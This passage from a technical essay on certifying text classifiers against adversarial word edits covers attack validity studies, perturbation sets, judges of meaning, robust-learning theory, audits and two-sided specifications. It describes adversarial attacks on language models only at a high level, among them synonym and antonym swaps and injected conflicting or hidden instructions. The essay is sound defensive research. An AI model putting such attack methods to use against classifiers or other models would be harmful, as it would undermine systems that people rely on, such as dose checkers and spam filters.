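| Who altered the review | Sentiment preserved, successful attacks | Sentiment preserved, unsuccessful attacks |
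|---|---|---|
| crowd workers | 58% | 90% |
| genetic attack with Jia's modifications | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |

Heavier editing doesn't seem to explain the difference for the genetic attack. Among its texts that kept their sentiment, the unsuccessful ones had about twice as many changed words as the successful ones. (*TextFooler* and the fourth program succeeded on nearly every review, so they offer no comparison.)

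*Double Perturbation* (2021) found a similar effect when comparing the same synonym swap in original and slightly altered reviews. It describes a search for altered reviews on which the swap changes the classifier's answer. Human annotators judged that 85% of the original reviews kept their sentiment after the swap, compared with only 71% of the altered reviews the search had selected.

These results mean that studies of successful attacks overstate how often an ordinary member of S(x) has the wrong label. But other biases lower the estimate, because attack programs discard candidates that fail their similarity checks and usually change only a few words, whereas most members of a certified set differ from the original in many places.

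For certification, though, even one label-changing text in a set matters, and we can roughly estimate how many sets contain one from the figures of Mozes and colleagues. The genetic attack succeeded on 38.2% of reviews. If 14% of its successes and 2% of its failures changed the sentiment, it found a label-changing text for about 7% of all reviews, so a perfect classifier's certified accuracy on such sets could be at most about 93%. Jia's group reported a best certified accuracy of 74.2%, well below this limit, so these figures don't prove that any of their certificates guarantees an error. In the digit experiments, by contrast, the limit was about 12%.

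The true limit for film reviews may be much lower than 93%, because the program searched for the classifier's mistakes, not for changes of sentiment. But the raters may have misjudged some reviews, which would make the limit higher. Nobody seems to have searched these sets directly for texts with a different label, as Tramèr's group did for digits.

### Tasks that tolerate fewer changes

Changing a word is much more likely to change the correct label in fact-checking than in sentiment analysis, where most words in a review have little influence on the label. In a 2024 competition, teams altered texts to fool classifiers that assess credibility, and people checked whether the texts had kept their meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that only 11% of one team's texts passed. In a sample the team examined, about half introduced a false fact, as when "Teck was a professional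 athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed a negation. For example, a claim that the film *Grease* did not have a soundtrack became a claim that it did.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), by another team, reports worse results. People judged 7% of its texts to have the same meaning as the originals, 63% to have a different meaning and 30% to be nonsense. Nearly all of these texts had fooled a classifier trained to resist attacks. This may partly explain the result, because when a classifier is harder to fool, a larger share of the texts that fool it are invalid. In fact-checking, changing a claim's meaning often changes the correct verdict, so a certificate that covered such edits would require the model to give true and false claims the same verdict.

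Newer attacks on sentiment classifiers still have this problem. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check texts from five attack programs. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly, but only between 61% and 66% of the altered ones. GPT-4o's mistakes on awkward texts may account for some of the drop.

Other studies report much higher validity. For *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers judged 100 altered prompts for language models and accepted at least 85% as equivalent to the originals. The researchers had first tuned each attack to preserve meaning, which suggests that careful settings help. In *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five students compared 800 exam questions with versions altered with the help of a language model. Across four question sets, they judged that the answer stayed the same in 91% to 99% of cases and the meaning in 87% to 94%, with the answer surviving more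 often in every set.

Even when most single edits preserve meaning, the share of texts that keep their meaning falls quickly as edits accumulate. When a language model judged edits from Tran's library, it rated 74% of single word-level edits as keeping the meaning. If the edits were independent, about 41% of texts would keep their meaning after three. This estimate is rough because the test used only six input texts. The model accepted every formatting change, such as extra spaces or line breaks, so a perturbation set that allowed only those changes could combine them with much less risk of altering the meaning.

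### Training against the wrong set

A set that is too broad does more harm when developers train a model to be robust over it. Chen and colleagues tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model, on two tasks. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase identification, it decides whether two questions from Quora are duplicates.

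They used the training method of Ye's group, which also comes with a certificate. At each step, it randomly replaces words with neighbours from an embedding without changing the training label. After each of 15 passes through the data, they tried two attacks. To test for sensitivity errors, the synonym attack looked for swaps from the same neighbour lists that changed the model's answer. To test for invariance errors, the antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the model kept its answer. They attacked only inference pairs labeled as entailment or contradiction, and only question pairs labeled as duplicates, so that an antonym would usually change the correct answer.

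On the inference task, training cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36% to 11%, but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. The antonym rate also rose on the Quora questions, from 45% to 50% for BERT and from 41% to 46% for RoBERTa. BERT's antonym rate rose on two further datasets as well. Smaller training batches made the model more resistant to synonyms and more vulnerable to antonyms. Accuracy on unaltered pairs changed by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the new errors.

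The embedding lists are one possible explanation. If a word's opposite is among its neighbours, training directly teaches the model to ignore the difference between them. The model may also learn to rely less on individual words in general, which would affect antonyms outside the lists too.

More than half the antonym attacks already succeeded before any robust training, so training made an existing weakness worse, by 7 to 11 percentage points on the inference task. Some successful attacks may also not reflect model errors. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a sentence calls the weather great and suggests going out. Changing "great" to "bad" leaves the suggestion in place, so the sentence still entails a call for outdoor activities. A model that keeps its answer is right, but the attack counts as a success.

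The trade-off also depended on the edit and the training method. When the attack added or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, vulnerability rose on the Quora questions but not significantly on the inference task. Training on attacks against the model instead of random swaps cut BERT's synonym rate on the inference task to 22% and left its antonym rate almost unchanged. On the Quora questions, it lowered the antonym rate from 45% to 36%. However, it protected less against synonyms than training on random swaps did.

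### Balanced training

Chen and colleagues then trained models on both kinds of edit. For each text x, their program makes one version x₁ with synonyms and another version x₂ with antonyms. The better of their two methods adds the following penalty to the ordinary training error:

λ · max(0, d(x, x₁) + m − d(x, x₂)).

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, m is a margin, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero when the antonym version is at least m farther from the original than the synonym version. Otherwise, training pulls the synonym version closer to the original and pushes the antonym version away.

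The next table shows the results for the inference task. Its averages for ordinary training differ slightly from the starting points above, which come from the paper's description of the training runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | random synonym swaps | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
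| BERT | balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | random synonym swaps | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Balanced training reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the Quora questions, it lowered BERT's antonym rate from 45% to 16% and its synonym rate from 21% to 16%. But more than twice as many synonym attacks succeeded after balanced training as after training on random swaps alone. These results were also measured against particular attack programs, and balanced training produces no certificate of robustness.

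The penalty is a version of the alignment condition in Tramèr's lemma, with a margin added. Balanced training enforces the condition only for the pairs its word lists supply, and it inherits the mistakes in those lists. Embeddings usually place "two" and "three" very close together, and neither word has an obvious antonym. A program that built its lists in this way could well treat "Take three tablets a day" as synonymous with "Take two tablets a day", and train the model to ignore the difference.

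## How capable the judge has to be

An embedding that puts "two" next to "three" is a very poor judge of dosage instructions. Almost any adult would do better, even without a pharmacist's training, which suggests that a judge might not need to be as capable as the model. Comparing two texts may be easier than answering a question about either. A judge used before the model is deployed can also spend more time on each pair and abstain on hard ones. These replies challenge premise 3, that deciding membership of M(x) without error is as hard as doing the task without error. They also challenge premise 4, that an error-free judge could replace the model and a fallible one needs a certificate of its own.

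### Comparing without answering

Anyone who reads English can see that "What is the trillionth decimal digit of pi?" and "Which digit is in the trillionth decimal place of pi?" mean the same thing, even though hardly anyone can answer them. People can recognize much everyday rewording without knowing the answer, so a judge can often be far less capable than the model.

Tramèr's lemma allows for such cases because it concerns a judge that is right about every pair. A few hard pairs are enough to make perfect judging as hard as the task, and they need not be contrived. Suppose a patient already takes Tylenol and asks whether she may also take a remedy containing paracetamol. An attacker changes "paracetamol" to "acetaminophen", another name for the same drug, which is the active ingredient in Tylenol. The judge has to know that the two names are equivalent to see that the questions are the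 same. A model that doesn't know this may approve a double dose, so the comparison requires the same knowledge that the task tests.

One could limit the judge to knowledge of ordinary English, so that two texts count as the same only if a speaker who knows no pharmacology would say they mean the same thing. This makes judging easier, but it removes the acetaminophen version from the perturbation set, so the certificate no longer covers it.

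A judge may even have to be more capable than the model. On the strict reading, two texts mean the same thing if each follows from the other. Texts can state formulas of first-order logic, and no program can decide for every such formula whether it is logically true. A perfect judge could decide this by comparing the formula with "Either it is raining or it is not", since the two follow from each other exactly when the formula is logically true. So no program can be a perfect judge of M(x), although a simple program may be able to tell whether a text is about logic.

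Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, consider it natural to require that a program can decide which inputs belong to a perturbation set. They give an example in which an undecidable set makes robust learning by computer trivially impossible. But decidability isn't sufficient. They also construct classifiers that no program can learn robustly even though the perturbation set is decidable, a program can learn them in the ordinary sense, and an idealised learner can learn them robustly.

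The tests by Morris give only limited support to the view that comparing is easier. Similarity models were harder to fool than classifiers, but the attack on them was also harder, because it had to replace at least three words with antonyms, while the attack on a classifier had no minimum. If a short review doesn't contain three words with suitable antonyms, the attack fails however bad the judge is.

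The antonym rule can also be wrong about meaning. In the phrase "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs", one attack changed "please" to "displease" and "love" to "hate". These two reversals largely cancel out, so the clearest remaining change was from "young" to "old" science fiction fans later in the sentence.

Morris also compared two similarity models. The Universal Sentence Encoder compares one vector per sentence, while BERTScore compares individual words in context. He varied the similarity required for acceptance and scored each model by how well it accepted attacks on classifiers while rejecting antonym swaps, with 1 as the ideal. The encoder scored between 0.383 and 0.730 across nine combinations of classifier and dataset. BERTScore scored between 0.290 and 0.590 and was lower in every combination, although earlier studies had found it better at evaluating translations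 and recognising difficult paraphrases. A judge's performance on ordinary pairs may therefore not predict its performance under attack.

### A slow judge, used in advance

A panel of pharmacists with reference books could spend minutes on each pair, and the model they helped certify would still answer in milliseconds. Whether this is practical depends on how many pairs the panel has to judge.

A 33-word review with eight substitutes for each word has 264 variants with one changed word and 33,792 with two. At ten seconds per variant, one person could judge the first group in 44 minutes and the second in about 94 hours. The variants with three changed words would take most of a year without a break, and there are about 3 × 10^31 texts when any number of words can change.

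If people have judged every text in S(x), nobody needs a sophisticated verifier, because anyone can run the model on all those texts. A set too large to check this way is also too large for people to judge text by text.

The judge could instead approve rules, since one rule can cover any number of texts. But a rule has to preserve meaning in every sentence it applies to, which is harder to establish than that two particular texts mean the same thing. The rule that exchanges "a day" and "daily" preserves the meaning of "Take 2 tablets a day" but can change the meaning of "Take 2 tablets a day before surgery". That instruction can mean two tablets on the day before the operation, but with "daily" it means two tablets every day until then.

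Judging in advance also requires already having the original texts. Developers have their test texts, so a slow panel can help them estimate how often the model is robust. But a spam filter keeps receiving new messages, and certifying each one requires a perturbation set for that message. Unless approved rules can supply the set, the judge has to work while the filter is running, so its speed matters again.

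### What learning theory requires

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that a learner that knows the perturbation set needs, in the worst case, the same number of examples for robust learning as for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reaches a similar bound with a simple method that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Each classifier has to minimise its worst-case error over the perturbation sets of its training examples, so the method needs a procedure that can search those sets. Both results assume a description of the perturbation set, which is not available for natural language.

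In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) give the learner no description of the perturbation set, here written S(x), but let it query what they call a perfect attack oracle. The learner sends a classifier f and a labeled example (x, y). The attack oracle, which has access to S(x), either confirms that f(z) = y for every z in S(x) or returns a z in S(x) for which f(z) ≠ y. It is different from the oracle O, which gives the correct answer for any text.

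Their simplest algorithm works as follows.

1. Send the current classifier and a training example to the attack oracle.
2. If the oracle returns an altered text z, add z to the data with the original label y and update the classifier.
3. Go on to the next example, and repeat the whole cycle until the classifier passes on every example.

The process ends because a good learner can make only a limited number of mistakes before it finds a classifier that fits. This limit, called the Littlestone dimension, depends on the class of classifiers the learner chooses from. If the dimension is d and there are m training examples, the algorithm needs on the order of m × d queries. To reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, m must be on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust.

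Some queries are unavoidable even with unlimited data. Montasser and colleagues consider classifiers that divide a row of n points into a left part and a right part. For some perturbation set, a learner that knows the whole data distribution still needs about ½ log₂ n queries, or about ten for a million points. The examples contain no information about which perturbation set is the right one, so the learner has to learn this from the oracle. Their more elaborate algorithm needs fewer examples but many more queries. Montasser later reduced its query bound from exponential to polynomial in two measures of the class's complexity.

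A perfect attack oracle is at least as powerful as a perfect judge. To test whether a text q is in S(x), we can define a classifier that returns y for every text except q and send it to the oracle with (x, y). If q is in S(x), the oracle must return it, because q is the only text the classifier labels differently; otherwise, the oracle confirms that the classifier is robust. One query is therefore enough to test whether any text is in S(x), provided the oracle accepts arbitrary classifiers, as the more elaborate algorithm requires. If S(x) is L(x), a few such queries are enough to classify any text, as with a perfect judge.

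So the theorems do not avoid premise 3. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that programming such an oracle still requires specifying the perturbation set, and that a perfect oracle is generally intractable even for simple sets. They conclude that researchers should count knowledge of the set as a resource and measure how much of it a method uses. Their definition of error also gives every text in the set the original label, so training on too broad a set teaches the classifier to make invariance errors.

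They also consider imperfect attackers, such as the attack programs developers actually have. A learner can train against one of these programs and get a guarantee, but only against future attacks by the same program. A stronger program may succeed far more often.

In another of their settings, the attacker is real and the classifier learns during use. After each attack, the learner sees the altered text and obtains its true label, perhaps from a person. The judge's job is modest because people have to examine only the texts that arrive. The number of successful attacks is at most d, again if some classifier in the class withstands all of them. For a neural network, however, d may be enormous. A network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^1,600,000,000 possible combinations of weight values. The general bound is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which allows 1.6 billion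 successful attacks.

### When the judge abstains

Partial knowledge of the perturbation set can also help. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume that the learner has a list of possible sets that includes the true one, such as nested balls of different radii. If some available classifier is perfectly robust at the true radius, the learner can choose the largest radius at which a classifier still fits all the training data. This radius is at least as large as the true one, so the learner doesn't need an attack oracle. Without a perfectly robust classifier, learning from examples alone can fail even for nested sets.

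When the possible sets are not nested, Lechner and colleagues let the classifier abstain. Suppose the attacker uses either typos or synonyms, but the learner doesn't know which. It can train one classifier to withstand typos and another to withstand synonyms, give their shared answer when they agree, and abstain when they don't. Whichever the attacker uses, one of the classifiers is nearly always right, so the combination is seldom wrong. Some problems that no learner can solve without abstaining, even with a perfect attack oracle, become solvable without an oracle if the learner can abstain. The method still depends on the list of possible attacks, and a list of only typos and synonyms doesn't cover an attacker who paraphrases whole sentences.

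Their definition of error penalises abstaining on an unaltered text but not on an altered one. This is reasonable for images, where an attack may leave unnatural noise. In text, a patient may write "one tablet every twelve hours" because that is how she talks, and an attacker may write the same words to confuse the dose checker. If the checker abstains whenever it sees those words, it blocks the attack but also leaves the patient's dose unchecked.

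The judge can also abstain. In logic, a program can search for a proof that two statements are equivalent and accept them only when it finds one. Such a judge never wrongly accepts a pair, but it may search forever when no proof exists. A judge of ordinary English could similarly accept only rewordings it can derive from reliable rules.

The developer then has to decide what to do with the pairs on which the judge abstains. Leaving these rewordings out of S(x) keeps validity high but coverage low, and an attacker can look for successful rewordings among them. Including them improves coverage, but the set for "Take one tablet every eight hours" may then contain "Take one tablet every twelve hours". Abstention therefore only lets the developer choose between a set that is too narrow and one that is too broad.

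### Language models as judges

Robustness studies in 2026 often use language models to check whether edits preserve meaning. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests. Most kept the original answer but paraphrased the problem or added spelling noise, irrelevant facts or conflicting instructions. For paraphrases, noise and added context, a model first checked whether the new text entailed the original. A language model then checked whether the meaning had survived or the added material didn't matter.

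The entailment check runs in only one direction, so it can miss additions that change the answer. Suppose Mia has 12 marbles and gives 5 to Tom, and the question is how many she has now. The added sentence "Tom then gives all of them back" leaves every stated fact true but changes the answer from 7 to 12. The second check has to catch this, so the judge has to work out how the sentence affects the answer, and for that it needs much the same ability as the models under test.

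Only the model judge checked whether adding a conflicting instruction, such as a command to ignore part of the problem, changed the task. With these instructions, all four tested models fell below 80% of their usual accuracy, which counted as failure. This was one of the study's two most consistent results, and it depends on the judge being right that the added instructions left the task unchanged.

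The other consistent result was that all four models did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem. A model judge had to confirm that these questions were unanswerable. This need not be circular, because a model may overlook an impossible premise while solving a problem but recognise it when asked directly whether the question has an answer. A judge can be more reliable than the model under test because it gets an easier question.

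Other researchers measure how often each type of edit preserves meaning. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs of texts, three times each. As a control, he included edits he had classed as changing the content, some of which inserted hidden instructions. The judge accepted 15% of these on average, compared with 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning. It can therefore distinguish the two groups, but not well enough to ensure that a set of accepted edits is valid. If half of all candidate edits changed the content, and the judge accepted 15% of those and every edit that preserved meaning, about 13% of the accepted edits would still change the content.

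In one plainly doubtful verdict, the judge marked as "same" a question that began "What is the capital of France" and a rewrite that began "Why did the capital of France". Tran also measured edit distance to make sure that the judge wasn't just approving texts that had barely changed, but this doesn't catch large edits that the judge wrongly accepts. He says the measurements characterise how well edits preserve meaning but don't guarantee that they do.

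The most capable models are much better, but a judge of perturbation sets has to be right about many similar texts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. Four independent answers that are each 97% reliable would all be right 89% of the time, so occasional errors could account for most of the drop.

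These figures probably understate how well the models would judge texts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much more on text than on images, which favors a slow judge. The models were also answering questions rather than comparing them. But even small error rates matter when judging a whole set. If each verdict is 97% reliable and errors are independent, the chance of judging all 264 one-word variants of the review correctly is about 0.03%. At 99.9% reliability, the chance is 77%.

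### What an audit can establish

A panel could judge a random sample from S(x) instead of every text in it. Suppose it examines 300 variants of a review and finds that all preserve the meaning. If a share p of S(x) were invalid, the chance of drawing no invalid text would be (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the panel can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the set is invalid.

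In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the set for a median film review has 10^31 variants, and 1% of that is 10^29. An attacker needs only one variant whose correct label differs from the original's. If the model is right about the original, the certificate guarantees that it is wrong about that variant, so the attacker doesn't need to test it first.

A larger sample helps very little. To show that a set of 10^31 texts probably contains no invalid text, the panel would have to examine nearly the whole set. If exactly one text is invalid, even a sample with no repeats must cover 95% of the set to have a 95% chance of including it.

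Random sampling also tends to miss the texts closest to the original, although attackers often change only a few words. Of the 3 × 10^31 variants of the 33-word review, about 34,000 differ from the original in at most two words, and a random sample of 300 will almost certainly include none of them. A better audit would check every one-word variant and then sample separately from texts with two changes, three changes and so on, but for the larger groups it would still establish only an average.

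Errors by the auditors weaken the result further. If they overlook 15% of invalid texts at random, finding none in 300 samples means the invalid share is below about 1.2% instead of 1%. If they always overlook one kind, such as a changed drug name, auditing more samples will not reveal it.

Coverage has to be audited differently, because a sample from S(x) contains none of the texts that the set leaves out. The panel could ask people to reword the original and count how many of their versions fall inside the set. If all 300 of 300 independent versions fell inside, then probably fewer than about 1% of rewordings by similar people would fall outside. But an attacker may write quite differently from the people who took part.

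### Certificates relative to a named judge

A developer who can't obtain an error-free judge can name the fallible one. Let J be a fixed program that compares two texts and answers yes or no, and let C be a finite set of candidate texts, such as all texts of up to 50 words. A certificate relative to J proves that

for every x′ in C, if J(x, x′) = yes, then f(x′) = f(x).

This statement is only about two programs, so it can be true even if J is a terrible judge of meaning. Certificates based on edit distance already have this form, where J outputs yes whenever two texts differ by at most r edits. Naming the judge therefore makes clear what the guarantee depends on, but doesn't make it stronger.

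Two further assumptions connect the certificate to meaning. The first is that J accepts every text in C that means the same as x, in which case the model gives the same answer to all of those rewordings. The second is that J accepts only texts with the same correct label as x. Then, if the model is right about x, it is right about every text J accepts. The set of accepted texts omits some rewordings if the first assumption fails, and includes texts with a different correct label if the second fails.

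Even an imperfect J provides some information. Whenever a certified model changes its answer on a true rewording in C, J must have rejected that rewording. So for rewordings from any source, such as a company's customers,

Pr(f(x′) ≠ f(x)) ≤ Pr(J(x, x′) = no).

If J wrongly rejects 2% of the customers' rewordings of certified texts, the model changes its answer on at most 2% of them. A panel can estimate J's rate of wrong rejections from a sample. But this rate is an average, and an attacker can search for texts that J wrongly rejects.

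The bound is least useful when J and the model make the same mistakes. If J used the model's own labels, every model would pass. Rando and colleagues warn of a similar problem in evaluations, where a defence that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly even if it is ineffective on the inputs the judge gets wrong. A language model that judges another model trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes, so a less capable judge that makes different mistakes could be more useful.

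J also has to give a definite answer, which the inconsistent models in *Jagged Judges* did not always do. A certificate would have to fix the judge's version, prompt and settings so that the same pair always gets the same verdict. Even then, the proof would be difficult if J were a large language model, because the verifier would have to work out how f behaves on exactly the texts that J accepts, and that set has no simple shape like a box.

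J is part of the certificate's definition, so we can know that the statement about f and J is true without certifying J. This stops the regress in premise 4 for the proof, but the regress returns if we ask whether J's verdicts match the oracle's.

For some tasks, people's verdicts can settle the question. If the correct sentiment of a review is whatever most readers take it to be, a large enough panel of readers defines the right answer. A dosage instruction is different because a panel of pharmacists can agree that two instructions are equivalent and still be wrong. For tasks like this, trust in J has the same basis as trust in a model without a certificate, which is that it has made few mistakes on the texts somebody has checked.

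## Guarantees that need no exact definition of meaning

A better judge would help developers find the meaning-preserving set M(x). Other replies try to avoid relying on M(x) by rejecting premise 2, which requires the perturbation set S(x) to match it. They offer proven guarantees about texts or outputs that a developer can describe without deciding exactly what counts as the same meaning.

### If the attacker makes only these edits

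The most modest reply is to read a certificate as a conditional statement that the answer stays the same if the attacker makes only the declared edits. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on deleted words says that the label holds for any deletion as long as the number of missing words and the distance that words move both stay below computed limits. The theorem's conditions don't involve meaning, so it can be proved without a judge of meaning.

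A certificate for one set also holds for every set inside it:

if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), and T ⊆ S(x), then f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in T.

This is true because T is a subset of S(x). A certificate for three word edits therefore covers every text with up to three substituted words, since substitution is one of the permitted edits. Huang and colleagues point this out when they compare *AdaptDel* with a method that certifies only substitutions. At the same radius, *AdaptDel* covers more texts, so comparing radii alone understates its advantage.

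T can also be S(x) ∩ M(x), the set of rewordings that lie inside S(x). The certificate covers all of them, so a developer can protect this part of M(x) even if nobody can say which texts it contains.

However, this does not help when the set is too broad, as with a radius of three in the tablet example. To avoid certifying an error, the developer still has to keep S(x) inside L(x), the set of texts with the same correct label. This is easy for a few hand-picked edits, such as exchanging "2" and "two".

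Certificates for individual changes don't automatically cover those changes in combination. Suppose the original sentence is "Take 2 tablets a day", and one certificate covers changing "2" to "two" while another covers changing "a day" to "daily". Together they cover "Take two tablets a day" and "Take 2 tablets daily", but not "Take two tablets daily". Certifying that sentence, which combines both changes, requires a separate proof.

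Whether a partial guarantee improves security depends on what else the attacker can do. Suppose a spammer can get past a filter with either a typo that takes one minute to find or a paraphrase that takes two. A certificate against typos increases the time an attack takes from one minute to two. But if a language model can write the paraphrase in a second, the spammer would already use the paraphrase, so the certificate adds no protection.

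The guarantee is much more useful if the surrounding software enforces the condition. For example, a clinic could require patients to describe their dose by choosing from a few fixed phrases. The declared set would then contain every text a patient can submit, so a certificate for that set would cover every edit a patient could make. However, patients could no longer describe their dose in their own words.

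A conditional guarantee can also be useful when nobody chooses the edits. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study random changes to prompts, such as typing errors and differences in formatting. They represent a prompt as n numbers inside the model and a random edit as independent changes to those numbers, each of size at most c. Consider one score that the model computes, such as its score for the answer "yes". Across a fixed collection of m prompts, with probability at least 1 − φ, every score moves by less than

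ε = C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ)).

Here γ limits how steeply the score can change, and C is an upper limit on the average shift that random edits cause. Zhou and colleagues reduce C by subtracting a constant from the score, which takes much less compute than retraining the model. This helps if the edits push the scores of different prompts in the same direction, but it can't help if they push high scores down and low scores up. In the experiments, the correction worked in some cases and not in others.

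The probability in this guarantee comes from random edits, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for the worst edit. The guarantee also still depends on a judgement about meaning, because Zhou and colleagues assume that their edits don't change it. That assumption can fail even for an ordinary typing error, since 2 and 3 are neighbours on most keyboards and swapping them can turn a safe dose into an overdose.

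### Two lists instead of one set

A model can pass any conditional certificate by giving every text the same answer. A two-sided specification prevents this by declaring one family of texts that the model must treat alike and another that it must tell apart. Balanced training uses both kinds of text to train a classifier, while *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* uses them to check an embedding.

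Write G_inv(x) for the developer's list of meaning-preserving edits, G_sig(x) for the list of meaning-changing ones, and E(x) for the embedding of x, scaled to length 1. The certificate records two radii and the gap between their squares:

R_inv = the largest distance from E(x) to E(x′) for any x′ in G_inv(x)

R_sig = the smallest distance from E(x) to E(x′) for any x′ in G_sig(x)

Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv²

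A positive gap means the embedding separates the two lists. Using squares avoids square roots, so Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, can do the arithmetic exactly.

The next table applies this to "Take 2 tablets a day" with three imaginary embeddings. All the distances are made up.

| Edited text | List | Embedding A | Embedding B | Embedding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
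| "Take two tablets a day" | meaning-preserving | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "Take two tablets daily" | meaning-preserving | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Take 3 tablets a day" | meaning-changing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Take 20 tablets a day" | meaning-changing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gap Δ² | | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0 |

For embedding A, R_inv is 0.3 and R_sig is 0.1, so the gap is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08 and the check fails. Embedding B passes, with a gap of 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Embedding C gives every text the same vector, so it is perfectly stable under rewording, but it also fails because its gap is zero.

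The paper proves a separate result for search systems, which compare a query with a document by multiplying their vectors. A listed rewording can change the similarity between the query and any document by at most R_inv, even without a positive gap. Suppose that, with embedding B, a leaflet has a similarity of 0.8 to the original instruction and the system retrieves everything above 0.5. Any listed rewording can lower the similarity by at most 0.2, so the system will still retrieve the leaflet.

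The developer chooses both lists. *Proof-Carrying Certificates* includes a lemma that adding texts to the meaning-preserving list can raise R_inv but never lower it, so an auditor's additions can only weaken the guarantee. For the same reason, extending the other list can only lower R_sig. If an auditor adds "Take one tablet every twelve hours" to the meaning-preserving list, with a made-up distance of 0.6 under embedding B, the gap falls from 0.12 to −0.20. A positive gap may therefore mean only that the developer left out the difficult rewordings.

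The paper's experiments measured how often the gap is positive for 209 short questions from a question-answering dataset. For each question, GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 edits that changed the meaning, and three other models checked them. The gap was positive for 30% of the questions with a commercial embedding from OpenAI and for 20% with an open one. The targets set in advance were 80% and 60%. The results probably fell short because a negation or a changed date alters only a word or two of a short question, while a good paraphrase may alter most of it.

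The result depended on which edits were on the lists. When the first list contained only changes of spacing, case or punctuation and the second only swaps of one named entity for another, the OpenAI embedding had a positive gap for 97% of questions. With full paraphrases on the first list and changes to a single attribute, such as a number, on the second, the figure was 45%. The paper names clinical dosage as a field where this limit matters. Tablet instructions are short, and changing one number can make them dangerous, so they fall into the hardest category. As one remedy, the paper suggests leaving heavy paraphrases off the first list, which makes the gap positive more often by narrowing what the guarantee covers.

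The results were much better for longer texts. With the OpenAI embedding, the gap was positive for all 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens, and with the other embedding it was positive for all but one. This held even when only a single attribute changed. That is surprising, because changing one date leaves nearly all of a paragraph's words in place. The result may depend on how GPT-5 wrote the edits.

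A developer could specify a classifier's behavior in the same way, by requiring the original answer on the first list and a different answer on the second. Every edit on the second list would then have to change the correct label, not just the meaning, which rules out "Take 1 tablet a day". The lists are short enough that the developer can run the classifier on every text.

A two-sided specification replaces M(x) with two lists of examples and places no requirement on any other text. The specification can be written down because it covers only the listed texts, but an attacker can use any unlisted one. *Proof-Carrying Certificates* records an assumption that the listed paraphrases are faithful, which the proof checker cannot verify.

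### Rules that may change the answer

A specification can also describe a linguistic ability, such as understanding negation, and require the model to give the right answer even when it differs from the answer for the original text. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define a linguistic rule as a procedure that turns a text into a set of new texts that still suit the task. Their rule for shallow negation, for example, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". The correct label changes from positive to negative, so the model must classify the new texts as negative.

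A model is semantically robust to a rule if its average performance on the texts the rule produces is at least p − τ, where p is its performance on the original text and τ is a small tolerance. This definition doesn't need M(x), because the new texts may differ in meaning from the original. It also can't reward a model for ignoring a change that matters. But it requires a correct label for every new text, whereas an ordinary certificate reuses the original label.

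La Malfa and Kwiatkowska get the labels from templates. One template for negation is "It is [false] that this [thriller] movie is [very] [good]". Words from lists fill the brackets, and the label is negative for every combination. They wrote similar templates for sarcasm and for mixed sentiment, where one sentence contains both praise and criticism. A person therefore has to judge each template and its word lists once, rather than every sentence.

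They then tested small neural networks trained on sentences from film reviews. All classified about 90% of ordinary test sentences correctly. The table shows their accuracy on the templates, which have two possible answers. "Bound training" means training with interval bound propagation, the method behind several word-substitution certificates. The results shown use the smaller of the two radii tested. An LSTM reads a text word by word while keeping a memory of what came before. A self-attention network weighs all the words against one another.

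| Model and training | Shallow negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary | 40.3% | 47.1% | 51.4% |
| Fully connected, bound training | 38.5% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| LSTM, ordinary | 47.7% | 51.1% | 55.8% |
| LSTM, with added examples | 63.9% | 63.6% | 48.1% |
| Self-attention, ordinary | 47.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| Self-attention, with added examples | 59.5% | 56.2% | 62.4% |
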